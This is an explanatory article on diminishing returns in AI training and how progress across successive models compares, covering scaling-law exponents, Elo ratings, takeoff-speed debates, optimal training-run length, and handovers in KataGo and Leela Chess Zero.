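# Diminishing Returns Across Successive AI Models: Gradual or Explosive Progress?

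## What is being compared: one model's training and a line of models

Diminishing returns in training an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the shrinking gains from each further unit of computation, data or time. A model typically improves quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Developers respond by building a successor that is larger, has a different design or learns by a different method, and its gains shrink in turn. Over a decade or more, performance across a line of such models can rise in small steps, in occasional large jumps, or at an increasing rate. The shrinking gains within each training run do not show which of these will happen.

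The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether AI progress would be gradual or explosive in 2008, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Hanson expected a gradual change over decades, like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected one taking between a few hours and a few years. The debate is now partly about current progress. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues relayed in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the developer Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

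### Models, training runs and tests

A model here is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a board position, a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a move, a label or the next word. Its parameters, or weights, are adjustable numbers that determine which output each input produces. A training algorithm sets them by feeding the model an example, measuring how far the output is from the desired one, and changing the weights slightly so that the error would have been smaller. It repeats this many millions of times or more.

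A training run is one continuous process of this kind, on data or on the model's own play in a game. For a leading language model, the main run, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. A second stage, post-training, adapts the resulting model, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. The usual measure of this work is compute, the number of arithmetic operations. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, a hundred trillion trillion, and compute for the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year.

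A fair test of a model uses questions that were not in its training data. A model with enough weights can memorise its examples, so a high score on them would reveal little about how it handles new ones. Developers therefore keep a set of questions, called a held-out test, away from training. This is easy with a fixed collection of photographs, but much harder with a language model that has learned from a large part of the internet, where test questions and their answers circulate freely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most developers neither track nor disclose this problem, known as data contamination. If a test leaked onto the internet between the older model's training and the newer one's, some of the apparent progress between generations is memorisation.

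### Error rate and Elo rating

The error rate is the share of test questions that a model gets wrong. It suits tasks with a known correct answer, such as naming the object in a picture. But it cannot fall below zero, so even if a line of systems keeps improving, its error rate on a fixed test must eventually level off. The same five-point drop can also represent different amounts of improvement. A system that goes from 50% errors to 45% has removed one mistake in ten, whereas one that goes from 10% to 5% has removed half of them.

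Games have no answer key, and the natural measure of strength is the result against other players. The Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised, converts such results into a number. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the formula is as follows, as set out by Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

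A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Suppose the ratings are 2400 and 2200. Then *d* is 200, the exponent is −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316. The expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76, so the stronger player should score about 76 points in 100 games. For the weaker player, *d* is −200 and the same formula gives 0.24. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The official table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), gives 0.92 because it uses a slightly different curve. The difference is too small to matter when chess programs are hundreds of points apart.

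The expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw. In a database of about 7.7 million rated games, Milvang found that the share of draws rose from 22% among players with an average rating of 1800 to 40% among those with an average of 2400. Two pairs of players with the same rating gap can therefore have quite different numbers of wins.

Ratings come from games within a particular pool of players, and only the differences between ratings are meaningful. FIDE describes its scale as arbitrary. A program that has only played its own earlier versions can have a very precise rating that can't be compared with a human grandmaster's.

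The formula also means that the choice between Elo and win rate affects whether progress appears to slow. Every 400 points of rating difference multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten. If a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 200 points a year, its expected score in successive years is 50%, 76%, 91%, 97% and 99%. Its Elo rating rises in a straight line while its expected score levels off, so someone who saw only the scores might conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

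### Three curves that people confuse

Claims that AI is "hitting a wall", or that it isn't, often rest on different graphs. A training curve follows one model through one training run, with compute, examples or hours on the horizontal axis. Every point on it is an unfinished version of the same model. A release curve plots each finished system in a series, usually from one developer, against its release date. The frontier is the best performance that any developer's system has reached by a given date, so it never falls, and it stays flat until a system beats the record.

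In the invented example below, one developer trains three models a year apart, each for four months. The figures are percentages of correct answers on the same held-out test.

| Time in training | Model A, released in year 1 | Model B, released in year 2 | Model C, released in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 month | 40 | 51 | 62 |
| After 2 months | 50 | 61 | 72 |
| After 3 months | 54 | 65 | 76 |
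| After 4 months (release) | 55 | 66 | 77 |

Each column is a training curve, and each one flattens, gaining ten points in the second month, four in the third and one in the fourth. The bottom row is the release curve, which climbs eleven points every year. An engineer who watched model A in its last month could reasonably say that training it further was hardly worth the money, and would be right, but that wouldn't help predict how model C would score. If a second developer releases a model that scores 72 midway between the releases of B and C, the first developer's release curve is still 55, 66, 77, but the frontier is 55, 66, 72, 77, and model C advances it by only five points.

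The numbers are made up, and a developer's next model is not guaranteed to be better. If B had finished at 56, the release curve would have flattened too. Whether real successors keep improving is an empirical question, and the training curve alone is not enough to answer it.

The same gap between curves appears in real data. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many standard tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 134.3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the following February, scored 141.8. That is a large step for one developer in four months, but it did not move the frontier, because OpenAI's o1 had already reached 142.7 in December. A release curve can also dip. Claude 2.1 scored 118.3, while its predecessor Claude 2 scored 119.5. The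 uncertainty on both scores is several points, so the two were probably about equal.

A successor model doesn't simply extend its predecessor's training curve to the right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of tests even though OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. On a graph of performance against compute, GPT-5 would then probably sit above and to the left of GPT-4.5.

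Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepared its frontier data in four ways: only models that set a record on release, only the main numbered releases of three large developers, the best score available on each day, and a smoothed version of those daily scores. The smoothing is needed because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. All four versions depend on what developers choose to publish, so they omit models used only inside the company that built them.

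### Gradual, abrupt and explosive

Progress is gradual when each new system lands close to where the earlier trend pointed. It is abrupt when a system lands well above that trend, once, and it is natural to express the size of such a jump in years of progress at the old rate. Progress is explosive when the rate of growth itself keeps rising. Four invented lines of systems show the differences, with one release a year and an arbitrary score:

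| Line of systems | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| Abrupt | 100 | 110 | 150 | 160 | 170 | 180 |
| One change of pace | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 |
| Explosive | 100 | 110 | 122 | 137 | 156 | 180 |

The last three lines all begin at 100 and end at 180, so they differ only in the path between. In the abrupt line, the system of year 2 scores 150 where the trend pointed to 120, a jump of 30 points, or three years of progress at the earlier rate. The line then returns to 10 points a year, so it contains a jump but no acceleration. In the explosive line, the yearly gains are 10, 12, 15, 19 and 24. No single release stands out, because each gain is only 2 to 5 points larger than the one before, but this is the only one of the four lines in which the pace keeps increasing throughout.

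In the line with one change of pace, the yearly gain doubles in year 3 and then holds steady. This single acceleration is easy to mistake for explosive growth, which needs something that keeps raising the rate. The usual candidate is AI that helps to build better AI.

A growth rate can be measured in absolute or percentage terms. A quantity that doubles every year makes bigger absolute gains each time, but its percentage growth is constant, so it forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Growth in such a quantity is explosive if its doubling time keeps getting shorter. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the next three and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Physical limits prevent any real quantity from completing this path, but one might follow it for a while.

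Actual records of language models mix these shapes. For three of the four measures it examined, Epoch AI got the best fit from two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. The line for reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the other. But several curves of continuous acceleration fitted nearly as well, so the data could not establish the exact form. A single new result does little to settle the question. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in November 2026, above the earlier trend and five points over the previous record, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) cautioned in *The Epoch Brief* that it was only one data point. It could be a jump, the start of a steeper line, or scatter.

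*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a clearer example of progress speeding up without a jump. It uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days. The doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and about 135 days in the part of 2025 that Greenblatt had seen. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, and Greenblatt saw no very large jump.

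These terms describe the shape of a curve, not how long the change takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs of advanced AI by duration. In AI Impacts' summary of his categories, a "slow takeoff" lasts decades or centuries and a "fast" one lasts minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that comes closer to describing shape. Takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff involves an enormous acceleration. It is slow only in that people would live through the four-year doubling first.

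The pace of progress affects how much warning people get before a new capability arrives. If progress is gradual, somewhat weaker systems come first, and developers and governments can test them, watch them fail and adjust. If it is abrupt, the necessary safeguards must be ready beforehand, without trial and error on anything similar. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* draws this contrast in detail. Explosive progress gives warning, but each interval for reacting is shorter than the last. Delay does the most harm where evidence is slow to gather. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early action may entrench measures that don't work and late action may leave people exposed. Even a smooth curve can mislead people about how much the next step will matter. The essay on the 2008 debate and its sequel imagines an AI whose effective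 IQ triples every year. The step from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while the step from 66 to 200 transforms society, though the two steps are the same size on a logarithmic graph.

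## Why returns fall within a single training run

A language model trains by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. Its loss on each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30 and one hundredth gives 4.61. The pretraining loss is the average over text held out of training, measured in nats. It falls more and more slowly during a run, and most of the reasons also apply to game-playing programs.

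### Common patterns come first

At the start of training the weights are random, so nearly every prediction is bad and almost any text helps. The model soon learns common words, then spelling, punctuation and ordinary grammar, because these occur in every sentence. What remains to be learned is rarer, such as the plot of a particular novel, and the model may process a lot of text before the same information appears again.

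The corrections also get smaller. The gradient, which sets how far and in which direction each weight moves, depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the actual next token. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.99, the gap is 0.01 and the weights hardly change. Late in a run, the model predicts much of the text this well. Some of the remaining large errors come from words nobody could have predicted, like a stranger's surname, and the corrections from those largely cancel out because they point in many directions.

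Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, describe a simple theory by Michaud and colleagues that gives a formula for these falling returns. In the theory, language consists of separate patterns, the k-th most common pattern appears with a frequency proportional to 1/k^z, and a model learns the patterns in order of frequency. After the model has learned n patterns, the remaining loss is proportional to the combined frequency of the patterns it has not learned, which shrinks as n^(1−z). If z is 1.1, the remaining loss shrinks as n^(−0.1), so the model must learn 1,024 times as many patterns to halve it.

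Neumann and Gros tested the idea on AlphaZero, which trains a neural network to play a game by having it play against itself and search ahead through possible moves. In Connect Four, the networks were most accurate on the most frequent positions, even though these are the hardest for a conventional solver. Accuracy fell gradually as positions became rarer, without the sharp step in the theory, probably because board positions aren't independent patterns. In Checkers and Oware, the largest networks played worse than medium-sized ones. Late positions are unusually frequent in those games, and the large networks got better at them at the expense of early positions, which matter more.

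Uneven frequencies can't be the whole explanation, though. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small models to predict random walks on a random network of about 8,000 points without that skew, and the loss still followed the same kind of curve. Even a program that just counts how often one item follows another has diminishing returns. Its excess loss is roughly proportional to 1/D, where D is the number of examples, so going from one million examples to two million cuts it by about half, the same fraction as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

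A run eventually reaches a limit, either because the network is too small to learn more patterns or because it has learned most of what it can from a finite body of text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) gives a formula for how much extra compute can improve a fixed model on a fixed text, and separates runs that are short of compute from those short of data or parameters. The task also limits improvement. No model can do better than perfect play in a board game, and even an ideal language model would have some loss because many words could reasonably follow a phrase like "She opened the".

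### The scaling law

Researchers summarise all this with a formula that they fit to the results of many runs:

L = E + A · C^(−a)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute. The rest of the loss, A · C^(−a), is the reducible loss. A sets its overall size, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

If the exponent a is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, a cut of about 11%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much, because (2^20)^(−0.05) is one half. A developer who had spent $1,000 would need to spend about $1 billion.

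That exponent is at the pessimistic end. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated 0.057 in 2020, and later estimates are mostly higher. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured 0.093 on small models. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use 0.155, which comes from experiments that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the data from those experiments, they got 0.16 with one method and 0.178 with another. The differences matter a lot:

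| Exponent a | Share of reducible loss that ten times the compute removes | Increase in compute that halves the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | 1,000,000 times |
| 0.093 | 19% | 1,700 times |
| 0.155 | 30% | 90 times |
| 0.178 | 34% | 50 times |

Some of the disagreement comes from how the formulas were fitted. Several early studies left out E, so their formulas needed a smaller exponent to account for the flattening near the floor. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out E can understate exponents by more than a factor of two. The exponent also depends on the text and how it is split into tokens, so there may be no single correct value.

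Even the more favourable exponents give steeply falling returns. *Meek Models* gives the loss L after C operations as L = 1.7 + 1070 · C^(−0.155). A run of 10^20 operations ends at a loss of 2.55, and runs of 10^22, 10^24 and 10^26 end at 2.12, 1.90 and 1.80. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.43, while the last lowers it by only 0.10 and adds ten thousand times as many operations.

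### A longer run or a larger model

The formula above describes the best model for each budget, with its size chosen to suit. Training one fixed model for longer is a different thing, and its returns fall faster. A model with N parameters that trains on D tokens uses about 6ND operations, and Hoffmann and colleagues gave each quantity its own term:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

A longer run increases D and shrinks the last term, but A/N^α stays where it is. The refit by Barkeshli and colleagues has E = 1.82, A = 478, B = 2,144, α = 0.347 and β = 0.367. With those values, the two strategies compare as follows:

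| Training compute | Loss of a 1-billion-parameter model trained for longer | Loss of the best-sized model | Approximate size of that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 1 billion |
| 1.2 × 10^21 | 2.33 | 2.29 | 3 billion |
| 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.24 | 2.13 | 10 billion |
| 1.2 × 10^23 | 2.20 | 2.02 | 34 billion |

The billion-parameter model's loss can never fall below about 2.17, however much text it trains on. The second decimal place is not very reliable, because these losses are calculated from the formula rather than measured in training runs, and Barkeshli and colleagues found that separate curves for each model size fit the data better.

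Developers have misjudged the balance between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised increasing model size much faster than data. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), both models used the same compute, but Gopher was trained on a quarter of the data. Some of the apparent diminishing returns to larger models had come from training them on too little text.

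On a graph of many training runs, each curve flattens and a larger model's curve passes below it. The lower edge of these curves is the frontier for that kind of model, and it is fairly predictable. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) fitted this frontier for an unusual type of network whose units communicate in discrete pulses. The fit predicted a loss of 2.74 for a run with ten times more compute than any in the fitted data, and the actual loss was 2.76.

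Some developers deliberately train a small model well past the efficient point. A small model is cheaper to run, so the extra training can save money overall if many people will use the model, as *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes. A nearly flat training curve may therefore reflect a sensible business decision.

### Hex, Connect Four and Pentago

Some games allow a cleaner test because researchers know exactly what perfect play is. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero to train about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against one another, with 1,024 games per pairing. He set the zero point of the Elo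 scale at the rating of MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on these boards.

Each run followed an S-curve from random play up to a plateau. The best result at each level of compute also followed an S-curve, which levelled off at perfect play. On the sloped part of that second curve, ten times the compute added about 500 Elo, so doubling the compute added about 150. A 150-point advantage gives an expected score of 0.70, close to Jones's rule of thumb that a player with twice the compute wins two games in three. Performance changed smoothly, without the sudden spikes Jones had wondered about, which might have indicated that a model had learned some key insight.

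The compute required for perfect play rose sevenfold with each increase in board size. A budget just large enough for perfect play on one board was therefore too small on a larger one, where more compute would still improve play. A plateau can thus be due more to the task, since perfect play can't be improved, than to the method.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran similar experiments on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players form lines on a board whose quarters rotate. They trained networks with layers between 4 and 256 neurons wide, repeated each run six times from different random starts, and rated 1,326 agents in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago. They measured playing strength on a scale where a tenfold increase equals 400 Elo points. In both games, strength grew in proportion to compute to the power of 0.55, so ten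 times the compute added 220 Elo points (400 × 0.55). With ample training, ten times the parameters added about 350.

The improvement stopped only near perfect play. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros's largest networks came within 10 Elo points of a solver. Nobody knows why the same increase in compute raised playing strength more than twice as much in Hex. The games differ, and so do the networks, since Jones varied their depth as well as their width.

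In these experiments, a network kept improving well after the point where a larger one would have made better use of the compute, so the most efficient policy was to stop training long before improvement levelled off. The published training curves of AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero have long, nearly flat tails, and Neumann and Gros suggest that networks up to 100 times larger could have played better for the same training compute. This assumes that a law found in two small games also holds for chess and Go, but they did not test this.

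### Can small budgets catch up?

Gundlach and colleagues argue in *Meek Models* that if returns fall this steeply, the advantage of spending more will eventually disappear. They compare a leading developer, whose spending on training grows 3.57-fold a year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. They assume that both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold.

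Suppose both start with 10^20 operations. According to their formula, the gap in loss widens to about 0.20 after a little over three years, then narrows to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By year ten the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much. With the older exponent of 0.057, the gap takes about a decade to peak. (The twenty-year figure shouldn't be taken literally, since the leader would be spending over $100 trillion.)

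The mathematics is sound, but the supporting data are weak. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap between the best models and the best cheap ones had narrowed on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. But the gap was largest in 2023 and 2024, earlier than their training calculation implies, and a comparison by parameter count was inconclusive.

The assumption that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms looks weak. Gundlach and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated that all the innovations they considered made a large 2023 training run about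 3,360 times more efficient, but a run of 10^16 operations perhaps only 20 times more efficient. If so, small developers would catch up more slowly than *Meek Models* predicts.

Developers also differ in know-how. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, but finds that to build an equally good small model, one developer may need as much as 61 times the compute that another does. A skilled developer can make up for much of a lack of money, though an average one can't count on doing so.

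The argument also assumes a fixed distribution of data. E is the lowest achievable loss on one kind of text, and the leader's returns vanish only if its loss keeps approaching E. A developer that adds synthetic data or reinforcement learning changes what the model is learning, so the model's loss follows a different curve. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this and are unsure whether their model applies in such cases. Competitors can copy a new method, though, and would then start closing the new gap.

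Returns also fall because the objective is fixed. Loss has a floor, so any two models that keep improving must converge on it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, proves that this holds for every measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on an exam. If a measure has no upper limit, the gap between two models closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, assuming performance behaves smoothly. Elo grows faster than that, with the logarithm of compute. At 220 points per tenfold increase in compute, a leader whose compute grows 3.57 times faster each year would gain about 120 Elo a year on its rival until it reached perfect play.

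Whether meek models catch up depends on what users value. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers with coding agents. One checks the work every few hours and wants a higher success rate, which can't exceed 100%, so expensive models gradually lose their appeal. The other wants the longest task the agent can complete with tolerable reliability, and keeps benefiting from a better model.

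### How a small fall in loss can matter

The loss is an average over all tokens, and a valuable skill may affect very few of them. Arithmetic, for example, makes up a tiny share of ordinary text, so a model that learns it will gain a useful skill but barely lower its average loss.

Some skills also appear only below a certain loss. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. On eight tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems, models of every size did no better than chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve. Models with equal loss had about equal scores, regardless of size. The 2.2 threshold is specific to that text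 and tokenizer.

Such gains are hard to forecast from the loss. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) tracked individual questions from a multiple-choice science test. The log probability of the right answer correlated strongly with training compute for about 90% of the questions, but its probability relative to the other options did so for only 40%. A model picks the most probable option, so its score also depends on how much probability the wrong answers get, and that varies less predictably.

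Long tasks magnify small improvements. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting this to one half gives the formula in Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*:

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without error, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% gives it the same chance on a 693-step task. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, even though the length of task the model can complete has grown tenfold.

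Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of five-letter words, then naming one word per turn and asking for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best in this experiment, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns. Contrary to the formula's assumption, accuracy per step was not constant, because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. Models that reason before answering did not have this problem, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

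Even with compounding, the improvement takes a lot of compute. On simple assumptions, Fogelson and colleagues show that a model's error rate is roughly proportional to its reducible loss, so halving the errors takes about 90 times the compute. The task length H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so doubling H would also take about 90 times the compute. A leading developer whose effective compute grew 14-fold a year would need about 20 months to do that, whereas METR's time horizons had historically doubled about every seven months. This rough arithmetic suggests that lower pretraining loss accounts for only part of the progress, and that much of the rest came from changes in how developers built and trained each successor.

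## How developers hand over to a successor

Developers eventually stop improving a model and start working on its successor. They choose when to stop, what to change and what to keep from the old model, which might be its weights, its training data or nothing. Game-playing programs are useful for studying these choices because several projects have published ratings from before and after each handover.

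### When to stop a run

One reason for developers to end a training run is to spend the remaining compute on a larger network. Another, which would apply even if returns never diminished, is that chips and training algorithms keep improving, so a developer who starts later can overtake one who started earlier. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) calculated how long a run can last before this happens.

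Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline T, and spends the whole budget on chips on the starting date S. The computing power that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g. By the deadline, the run has used

compute = H · e^(gS) · (T − S)

where H is a constant that includes the budget. Starting later makes e^(gS) larger and T − S smaller. If the developer waits one more month, the chips improve by a fraction g (measured per month), but the run loses one month out of T − S. With twenty months left that costs a twentieth of the run, and with five months left it costs a fifth. Waiting pays until the two effects are equal, which happens when

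T − S = 1/g

A run longer than 1/g would have got more compute from the same money by starting later. The answer depends on what the developer expects to improve while it waits:

| What improves over time | Combined rate g per year | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

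The last two rows assume that the developer can't add chips once the run has begun. A developer that can add chips has no reason to wait for a bigger budget, because it can spend new money as it arrives. Sevilla and colleagues added a calculation for this case in May 2026 and got a limit of 10.2 months with all three kinds of improvement.

Epoch AI now estimates that each year algorithms become 3 times as efficient and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. The continuous rates are the natural logarithms of those numbers, 1.10 and 0.30, so g is 1.40 and the limit is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. The length of training runs for the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. If that continues, runs will reach the limit around May 2027, though it could be as late as 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training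 compute since 2018, so developers would then need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

The limit is soft. By the formula with updated rates, a six-month or twelve-month run gets about 94% as much effective compute as an 8.6-month run that ends on the same day. An eighteen-month run gets 70% and a two-year run 46%. A few months either way therefore make little difference, but a developer that trained for two years would end up well behind a rival that started more than a year later with the same budget.

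*Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* compared the argument with 95 past runs and concluded that developers mostly don't plan this way. The longest run took six months, which is within all but the strictest version of the limit. But the average run used a type of chip that was 2.5 years old and about half as cost-effective as the best available. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said that hardware and software improvements are too hard to predict to schedule a run around. The original calculation also leaves out that a developer can use its chips for something else after the run, which makes it cheaper to buy them late. In a comment on the post, a member of Epoch AI agreed that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still expected runs to stay under about a year.

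The argument seems best read as a rough ceiling, and it does little to explain why any particular run ended when it did. It also assumes that the developer keeps the same algorithms from the first day. A developer that could move a half-trained model onto a better design, as some of the projects below did, would have less reason to wait.

### KataGo: training the successor alongside

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by playing against itself. Its developer, David Wu, began with a small network and replaced it with larger ones during training. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2020) explains that the current network plays the games that serve as training data, while the next larger network trains on the same data without playing. The larger network takes over the playing when its average loss falls to match the smaller one's. The loss measures how badly a network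 predicts the result of each game and the moves that a search ahead would favour.

The network consists of blocks, which are groups of layers. The number of channels in each layer determines how much the network can record about each point on the board. The table shows the four networks of Wu's 19-day run. The compute figures follow from his rule of thumb that the work per position is proportional to the number of blocks times the square of the number of channels. KataGo published the ratings later.

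| Blocks and channels | Days in use | Relative cost per position | Elo at the end of its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 96 | 0 to 0.75 | 1 | −1146 |
| 10 and 128 | 0.75 to 1.75 | 3 | −476 |
| 15 and 192 | 1.75 to 7.5 | 10 | 327 |
| 20 and 256 | 7.5 to 19 | 24 | 908 |

Early games are nearly random whatever the size of the network, so it makes sense to save compute by having a small network play them. By the time the small network has little left to learn, the larger one has caught up and can start playing at the same level.

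Progress slowed with each larger network. The 10-block network added 670 Elo points in its one day as the main network, while the 15-block network added about 140 a day and the 20-block network about 50. This is partly because larger networks need more compute per position, so they play fewer games in the same time. With only the smaller networks, though, progress would have levelled off sooner.

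By the end of its training, KataGo was slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero for Go, and won 239 of 400 games against it when both programs searched equally far. ELF OpenGo had trained on 2,000 graphics chips for about two weeks, while KataGo used fewer than 30 for 19 days. Wu estimates that KataGo needed about 50 times less computation.

It is unclear how much of this comes from growing the network. Wu removed six other improvements one at a time in two-day runs, and found that each had sped up learning by a factor of 1.25 to 1.65. They included varying the depth of search between moves and asking the network to predict who would own each point at the end of the game. Multiplied together, these factors give a speedup of about 9 times, which Wu suspects is too low because several of the improvements were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended.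 He did not run a version that used the largest network from the start, so nobody knows how much of the remaining gap comes from the switching rule.

### What happens to a model after its successor arrives

KataGo's next run, which began in December 2019, offers a rare look at what a model would have done if its developers had kept it. On day 38 they stopped using the 20-block network to play training games and handed over to two larger ones, but they went on training it alongside them. KataGo's ratings for the three networks were:

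| Day of the run | 20 blocks | 30 blocks | 40 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 1346 | 1412 | 1406 |
| 78 | 1455 | 1551 | 1554 |
| 117 | 1529 | 1643 | 1687 |

The old network was still improving. It gained 183 points over these ten weeks, while the 40-block network gained 281. The old network was learning from games that the bigger networks played, and without them it would probably have improved more slowly.

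These ratings compare the networks at equal amounts of search, but the 40-block network takes about twice as long per position. The KataGo project estimates, on the page for its current public run, that doubling the speed is worth roughly 150 to 250 Elo. If that also held in the earlier run, the 40-block network's 158-point lead on day 117 would have mostly or entirely disappeared in games with equal thinking time. By the end of the run its lead was 274 points, so it would still have been ahead in such games.

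The same run shows that a plateau can be misleading. Between day 117 and day 145, the 40-block network's rating rose only from 1687 to 1690, and a developer might have concluded that it was time for a still larger network. The developers then cut the learning rate, the setting that determines how far each correction moves the weights. A high learning rate speeds up progress, but it keeps the weights jumping around a good solution without settling into it. By day 157 the rating was 1919, a gain of 229 points in under two weeks with no change in the network's size or design. So a run can also level off because a setting needs changing, even if neither the network nor the task has reached its limit.

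### Leela Chess Zero: starting again

Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that applies AlphaZero's method to chess, has tried more drastic handovers. In August 2018 its developers decided that their training run, test10, had reached its limit. According to the project's *Training run reset* (2018), they discarded test10's weights and games and started a new run, test20, from random play, much as DeepMind had done when it moved from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero.

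The developers had accumulated changes that they wanted in the successor from the beginning. One fixed a bug that had kept the network from using the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. That number matters because a player can claim a draw after each side has made fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. The developers also changed how widely the search explores, made the batches of training examples larger, and planned to produce about 40 new networks a day, compared with about four when test10 started.

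The developers expected test20 to need six or seven weeks after the restart to overtake test10. At first its prediction error jumped when it should have dropped, and the volunteers' computers sat idle for more than a day while the developers adjusted the settings. During those weeks test10 was still the project's best network, so the project's best performance did not improve while test20 worked up from a low starting point.

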